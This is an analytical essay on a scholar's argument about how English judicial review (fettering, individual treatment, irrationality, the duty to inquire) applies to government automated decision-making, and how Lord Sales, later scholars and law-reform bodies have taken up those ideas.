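The rule against fettering comes from the House of Lords' 1970 decision in *British Oxygen*. A ministry had discretion to give grants for industrial equipment, and its policy was to refuse them for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent millions of pounds on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The judges allowed the policy, as long as the ministry was willing to listen to an applicant with something new to say. Courts apply the rule more strictly in some cases than in others. Williams cites a 2014 immigration case in which the court let officials apply a policy more or less automatically.

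On this basis, an official who follows the software's suggestion without further thought will find it difficult to defend the decision, unless legislation authorises it. Williams also warns about officials who do think but trust the machine too much. They may show automation bias, believing the machine even when other information contradicts it, or automation complacency, watching it less carefully because they don't expect it to fail. She thinks the rules against fettering and delegation can guard against both.

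She finds support in *Bridges*. The "human failsafe" of having people check each alert had impressed the lower court, but the Court of Appeal gave three reasons why it didn't satisfy the equality duty:

- The duty concerns the process an authority follows, not the substance of its decision.
- People make mistakes too, especially when they identify strangers, which is why judges warn juries about eyewitnesses.
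- The check did nothing about the actual complaint, which was that the force hadn't found out whether its software might be biased.

Williams takes this to mean that the human check made no difference. But the judges were considering only the equality duty, and only their reminder that people make mistakes also applies to fettering. In a fettering case a human check could be decisive, because the court asks whether someone with the power to decide otherwise really considered the case.

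In *Loomis*, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin held that a risk score must not be the determining factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The sentencing judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Williams compares this with English cases in which the courts accepted councils' formulas for allocating disability support, partly because the result was only a starting point.

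It is hard to find out what influenced an official. The trial judge in *Loomis* said afterwards that the sentence would have been exactly the same without the scores, and the justices accepted this. But a judge influenced by automation bias might say the same in good faith. In Houston, the teachers alleged that supervisors had to align their classroom ratings with the test-based scores, which would have meant the ratings were no longer independent of the scores. The district denied the allegation.

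Records of how often officials disagree with their software would help a court assess whether they are using their own judgment. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with tools like COMPAS in about 10% of cases. If an authority's officials had never overruled their software, a court could reasonably ask why, although the reason might simply be that the software is good.

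An experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) suggests that wrongly rejecting advice is a problem as well as over-reliance. It compared 1,592 members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Caseworkers with a backlog of benefit claims may have more reason than cadets to go along with the software. But if officials behave like the participants, the rule against fettering addresses the rarer mistake. It also doesn't help someone who loses out because an official considered good advice and wrongly rejected it.

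### Prediction and individual treatment

Williams argues that software doesn't treat people as individuals just because it takes account of many personal details. She compares it with the cancer drug vemurafenib, which works only on cancers with a particular genetic mutation. Research identified the kind of patient who might benefit, but doctors still test each patient for the mutation before offering the drug. Patients can also refuse treatment.

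When an authority's software predicts that someone belongs in a category, the authority usually doesn't test the prediction further, and often can't. The person can't opt out. However narrow the group, the prediction is still a generalisation about similar people. Williams thinks an official who has a general rule but is willing to depart from it may treat people more individually than the software does. She adds that the generalisation is most likely to harm people already at a disadvantage, because the data reflect that disadvantage.

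One objection is that officials generalise too, often from less information. A model that weighs fifty facts about a claimant may reflect her circumstances better than an official who has skimmed two pages of her file. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted that COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. But it thought the scores could help a judge reach an individualised sentence by adding information, because many criminal justice decisions otherwise depend on intuition or standard practice.

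The drug comparison also proves less about software than it seems to. Nobody can test today whether a person will commit a crime next year, so a judge who predicts this without software is also generalising from other offenders.

Williams writes that prediction remains different from individual treatment "unless the micro-targeting is as accurate as case-by-case individual decision making". Her objection therefore depends on evidence, and it would fail if tests showed that a model made fewer mistakes than officials, by whichever measure mattered.

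Williams may not have needed to concede so much. *British Oxygen* gives people a chance to raise something policymakers hadn't thought of. Suppose software stops a woman's benefit because she missed three appointments, and she missed them because she was in hospital. If the model has no input for that, its accuracy across thousands of other claimants doesn't help her. An official could listen to her and change the decision. This argument for human judgment would hold even if the model were more accurate than officials overall.

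### Necessity, irrationality and feedback loops

The last grounds Williams considers concern the substance of a decision. An authority could defend full automation under the necessity step of proportionality by showing that software that only advised officials would have worked less well. Officials cost more and take longer, and if they reject good advice as often as people did in the West Point experiment, they may make the results worse. A claimant could answer that a hearing is worth having anyway. Lord Reed noted in *Bourgass* that letting people take part in decisions about them has ethical value, apart from any information they contribute.

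Williams also argues that a discriminatory system will probably fail the necessity step. If an authority doesn't need to treat one group badly, it is hard to see why it needs to treat another that way. She cites the 2004 case in which the House of Lords ruled against detaining foreign terrorism suspects without trial when British suspects stayed free. The argument works well against a rule that singles out a group, but it is less convincing against unequal error rates like those in the COMPAS dispute, which may be partly unavoidable.

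Her most original use of these grounds is against feedback loops, in which a system helps create what it is supposed to detect. In her example, a tool predicts that an offender will reoffend, so he goes to prison instead of receiving a community sentence, and prison makes him more likely to reoffend.

Ordinary testing could hide this. Suppose a tool labels 100 offenders high risk, and 50 of them would reoffend after a community sentence. Judges send all 100 to prison, and 60 reoffend after release. The tool's precision is then 60% instead of 50%, because ten more people reoffended than would have after community sentences. If its developers retrain it on these results, it will rate similar people as even riskier.

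Williams thinks irrationality may catch such loops better than the suitability step of proportionality, which demands little. English judges have sometimes demanded more under irrationality, striking down one measure because it was "not rationally capable" of achieving its aim and another because it did more harm than good. A tool meant to reduce reoffending that actually increased it would fit both descriptions.

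Proving this in court would be hard. The claimant would need to know how similar offenders had behaved after community sentences, and the court would have to allow for crimes prevented while offenders were in prison. Williams treats it as well known that prison increases reoffending, but the American Bar Association, in a warning cited by the Supreme Court of Wisconsin, said only that low-risk offenders may become more likely to reoffend when placed with more dangerous ones. On that evidence, the loop is most likely to start when a tool wrongly labels a low-risk person as high risk.

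The same tool could also reduce reoffending if judges used it to keep low-risk offenders out of prison, as the Wisconsin justices allowed. A court would therefore have to examine how judges used the scores as well as how the tool produced them. The justices said that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison. But they let judges consider it when deciding whether an offender could be safely supervised in the community, and an offender who can't be safely supervised there will usually go to prison.

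The Houston case suggests how difficult such a challenge might be. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas rejected the teachers' claim that the scores were irrational, even if all their criticisms were right, because governments may use "blunt tools which may produce only marginal results". The American test is very lenient, and one of the teachers' own experts had agreed that the scores were correlated with effective teaching. Someone challenging a feedback loop would have a better argument, because a blunt tool still does some good. But she would have to show that the system did more harm than good overall, and the authority would probably hold most of the data she needed to do so.

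## How judges and scholars have used the article

Lord Sales (2023), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, cited Williams's article three times in *Information Law and Automated Governance*, an April 2023 address to information lawyers that the journal *Judicial Review* later published. He was considering how a public authority can check software when the maker won't disclose how it works, and he suggested that Parliament set up an expert commission to inspect such software in confidence. In a footnote he described Williams's kitemark as "not dissimilar" to this idea.

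He had proposed the commission himself before her article appeared, in a lecture that the UK Supreme Court (2019) published. Williams cites the version of the lecture printed in 2020, but only on the danger that automation makes policies rigid, and she doesn't mention the commission when she proposes the kitemark. The footnote therefore shows that a senior judge thought the two ideas were alike, not that hers influenced him.

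The designs differ in what the inspectors would look at and whom they would serve. Williams's regulator would check confidential data and certify systems for public authorities to use. In the 2019 lecture, coding technicians, helped by lawyers and ethicists, would examine code and advise government, Parliament, the courts and the public. They would hear from interested groups and publish as much of their findings as they could. A court could also send them disputed software and get a neutral report instead of hearing rival experts.

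That makes Lord Sales's version more useful to judges, but access to code alone wouldn't have solved the problem in *Bridges*. The police there didn't know what faces the software had learned from, so Williams's version fits that case better. By 2023 Sales was including training data in the information that authorities need. He was also more careful than Williams about legal effect. She writes that using a certified system would amount to compliance with the equality duty, whereas he says only that a trusted commission would go a long way towards resolving the difficulties of disclosure. He had admitted in 2019 that such a commission would be expensive and would mean one expert elite monitoring another.

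He cites her a second time in passing, saying that lawyers still dispute what "meaningful information" means in the GDPR and referring readers to her summary of the positions.

The third citation matters more to his argument. He quotes Williams's point that machine learning finds correlations and doesn't judge relevance as a person would. He concludes that the common law will have to confront what relevance means and why it matters but, like Williams, he doesn't answer those questions.

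He takes the problem further into equality law. Suppose being male helps a tool predict reoffending. The aim of accurate prediction is neutral, so any disadvantage to men looks like indirect discrimination, which an authority can try to justify. But an individual man's score is higher partly because he is a man, which looks more like direct discrimination, which the authority can't justify. Williams deals with discrimination mainly through the equality duty and proportionality, both of which leave room for justification. If this is direct discrimination, a British authority might be unable to use sex as COMPAS did, however much it improved the predictions.

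Williams complains that the law of relevance was already unclear. Sinclair later made a similar argument in *Struggling to combat the code* (2025), that automation has amplified contradictions and ambiguities already present in administrative procedure. Sinclair was contributing to a forum on Ng's *Combatting the Code* (2025), which assesses government automation against five values: transparency, accountability, rationality, participation and efficiency. Williams works from the grounds of review instead, which is a narrower approach but more useful to a claimant deciding what to plead.

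### Whether courts are equipped

Williams wants judges to understand the technology in detail and work out which error measure matters in each case. Lord Sales was once much more doubtful about what judges could do. In the lecture published by the UK Supreme Court, he thought it unrealistic to expect the common law to play a major role in adapting to the digital age, because it changes slowly and the questions are so technical. He was discussing commerce and politics as well as government, and he expected the main response to come from legislation. By 2023 he had "no doubt" that the substantive law on administrative decisions would cope, although applying it wouldn't always be easy.

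In November 2025 Sales told government lawyers what would have to change. *AI and Public Law* (Sales 2025) covers much of the same ground as Williams without citing her. It cites several of the same cases on the grounds of review, but those cases are standard, so the overlap is weak evidence that he used her article.

Lord Sales mainly adds to Williams's article on procedure, about which she says little. In judicial review, judges normally decide on written evidence, seldom hear from experts and rarely order anyone to disclose documents. Lord Sales expects more expert evidence, sometimes with cross-examination. The Administrative Court had already said in 2018 that expert evidence may be relevant when a claimant alleges a serious technical error in an authority's reasoning. He thinks challenges to automated decisions are likely to qualify.

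Lord Sales would also make it easier to start a case. Authorities owe the court a duty of candour, which requires them to explain the relevant facts even when these damage their defence. He would apply this duty before the claim begins, because a claimant needs to know something about the software to persuade a judge that the case is arguable. He also wants judges to be more willing to extend the time limit. A claimant must normally act promptly and within three months at most, but Edgell's figures on the police software in *Bridges* covered about a year.

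His most important suggestion is that, if there are signs of a systemic problem, the court might require the authority to explain how its software works and what results it has produced beyond the claimant's own case. He reasons from other areas of law in which the party holding the information has to provide it. In a 2023 environmental case, for example, the claimant argued that having to put up money for the other side's costs would stifle its claim, but it lost the point because it hadn't told the court about supporters who might have paid.

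This would help people who can't access the data, but they would still have to find signs of a problem. It could also decide a case against an authority that doesn't understand its own software. Lord Sales mentions that courts might adjust the standard of review according to how opaque a system is. Williams expects closer review for nearly the opposite reason, because automation leaves explicit choices for a judge to examine. The two reasons can apply to different systems, so an authority might face closer review whether it chose a transparent rules-based system or an opaque model.

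Lord Sales is more cautious about challenges to a whole system. In 2019 he thought challenges to the adoption of software were in line with recent cases on the fairness of entire administrative systems, including the Court of Appeal's 2015 decision in *Detention Action*. In 2025 he warned against relying on that decision, because of the Supreme Court's ruling in *R (A) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2021).

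As Sales explains it, a court hearing a challenge to a policy must ask whether officials can operate the policy lawfully. The policy is unlawful if its requirements mean that a material and identifiable number of cases will be dealt with unlawfully. A claimant can't win just by showing a risk of unfairness, because a test based on risk gives judges no way to decide which risks are unacceptable and could draw them into a statistical exercise they aren't well equipped to do.

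Williams's article appeared in the same year and doesn't discuss *R (A)*. The case makes part of her programme harder to carry out. If software that stops benefits for missed appointments has no input for a hospital stay, a judge could see from the design, without statistics, that it would treat some claimants unlawfully. But if a claimant showed only that the software got 5% of cases wrong, the judge would have to say why 5% was too many, and Williams's theory of metric choice doesn't supply a threshold either.

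*R (A)* limits Williams's argument less than it first appears to. People can still challenge individual decisions, and a judge deciding whether a model's finding was reasonable will still need to know what its error rates mean. The ruling also may not apply neatly to software. Sales pointed out in 2023 that algorithms differ from policies because they produce a completely determined outcome. If such a system gets one case wrong, the fault must lie in the system, so a claimant who proved an error in a fixed set of rules would have shown what happens to everyone with the same data.

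*Bridges* also suggests that courts could require statistics without doing the calculations themselves. The judges there required an investigation of bias without saying how large a difference between groups would be acceptable. Lord Sales's burden of explanation would work similarly. In his 2025 lecture, he returned to the algorithm commission as a body to which courts could refer cases where a judge must evaluate the numbers.

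### The power to automate and the duty to inquire

On jurisdiction, Williams asks whether a model has correctly found that a statutory condition exists. Lord Sales, in his 2023 address, starts with an earlier question, whether the statute lets software take the decision at all. In *Khan Properties* (2017), a computer had automatically issued a £100 penalty for a late tax return. Social security legislation expressly allows a computer to make decisions if an official is responsible for operating it, but the tax statute required an officer to decide. The tax tribunal held that the automated decision wasn't permissible, and Parliament changed the law in 2020.

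Whether an authority has the power to automate a decision matters more since the 2025 Act, because the authority can now often satisfy data protection law without legislation that specifically authorises its software. It may still lack that power. Judges will have to decide this from statutes whose drafters never thought about software. Lord Sales expects them to consider what kind of decision Parliament had in mind, and he doubts that Parliament will find time to update each statute.

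Williams's article also omits the duty to inquire, which comes from the *Tameside* case, reported in 1977. In that case, Lord Diplock said that a decision maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. In his 2025 lecture, Sales suggests that this duty could require an authority to examine the risk of bias in the software it chooses.

Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, applies the *Tameside* duty to officials who act on an AI system's recommendation. The common law matters most in these cases because the Article 22C safeguards don't apply if the official's involvement is meaningful. *Tameside* suits these cases well, since a court could ask what the official or the authority had found out about the tool before relying on it.

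The duty would also extend Williams's argument about measuring bias to groups that the equality duty doesn't protect. It might require an authority to check, for example, whether its software makes more mistakes about people who move house often. But the authority need only take reasonable steps, and if it looked properly and found a problem, it would have satisfied this particular duty even if it then used the software anyway.

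*Tameside* doesn't settle which error measure an authority should look at. Neither does Sales's view that courts should check whether an official considered the system's "performance and accuracy in the live environment".

### Few judgments so far

Williams predicted that common law challenges would follow statutory ones, and that some would dispute the error measures behind a model's findings.

Authorities have continued to automate. Lord Sales reported in April 2023 that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had identified over 40 government algorithms. The charity's register listed 55 by 2025, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Public law litigation in the automated state*. The government's own register has more than a hundred examples.

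Litigation has been much slower. Tomlinson and McGurk wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Law*, after September 2025, that very few disputes about the use of AI in administration had reached a full judicial decision. This doesn't refute Williams, who gave no date, but it means courts had done little of the work she wanted them to do.

Some disputes involving software have come before other courts and tribunals. A case about the A-level algorithm was still in progress when Lord Sales spoke in 2023, but it concerned a freedom of information request. In *HMRC v Tooth* (2021), a taxpayer entered a loss in a blank space on his return instead of the box the tax authority wanted. The authority argued that this made the return inaccurate, partly because a computer would read each box separately. The Supreme Court said that a document's meaning doesn't change because a computer reads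 it. The ruling helps people challenge rigid software, but it doesn't address error measures.

The shortage of judgments isn't good evidence that the systems are lawful. Withdrawing the A-level algorithm and the visa tool solved the claimants' problem but left no precedent, and people can't easily challenge software they don't know about.

In *Judicial Review of AI in UK Government*, Tomlinson and Thomas warn that public bodies may spread the use of systems that later turn out to be unlawful, and that systems of doubtful legality may become deeply embedded. Such embedding has already affected how the government defends itself. Tomlinson and McGurk report that in one of the rare judicial reviews of a rules-based system, the department being challenged argued that losing could disrupt a significant part of its operating model and cost a great deal of money.

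Judges have said they won't let the prospect of chaos deter them from enforcing the law, but Sales had difficulty finding a case in which a court expected chaos and still granted a remedy. He suggests orders that do justice to the claimant but give the authority time to correct a generally effective system. A claimant who waits years for a ruling on error measures may therefore win and still see the software stay in use for a while.

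### Law reform

Williams mainly proposed developing the common law to address these problems, but her work was also connected to official law reform. Conference slides by Williams (2021) list, beside the article, a briefing paper for the Legal Education Foundation's response to a Law Commission consultation. The Commission, the independent body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, was consulting on its next programme of work.

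In September 2025 the Law Commission included public sector automated decision-making among the ten new projects in its *14th programme of Law Reform*. According to Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects*, the Commission said that developing a legal framework could reasonably be described as "the most significant current challenge in public law", and that judicial review was "not well-suited" to scrutinising automated decisions.

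That view is more pessimistic than Williams's. Lord Sales's lecture partly supports it, but most of the weaknesses he describes are procedural, such as short time limits and limited evidence. Legislation could correct those and leave the grounds of review largely as they were when Williams wrote. The Commission is considering both a general statute and narrower reforms for particular areas of government. Tomlinson and McGurk expect the project to take several years.

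Williams returned to the subject with the Stanford law professor David Freeman Engstrom in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Law* (2026), a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of Algorithmic Governance and the Law*. Her 2021 article had cited a report by Engstrom and colleagues on the use of AI in American federal agencies.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants faster action than the Law Commission is likely to provide. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published in September 2026, describes the law as "patchy and confused" and says that no single body co-ordinates the regulation of AI. The committee also objects that developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations often have less information and fewer resources. It thinks responsibility should fall on whoever is best able to prevent the harm.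 That would shift to manufacturers some of the investigation that Williams expects authorities to do before they buy a system.
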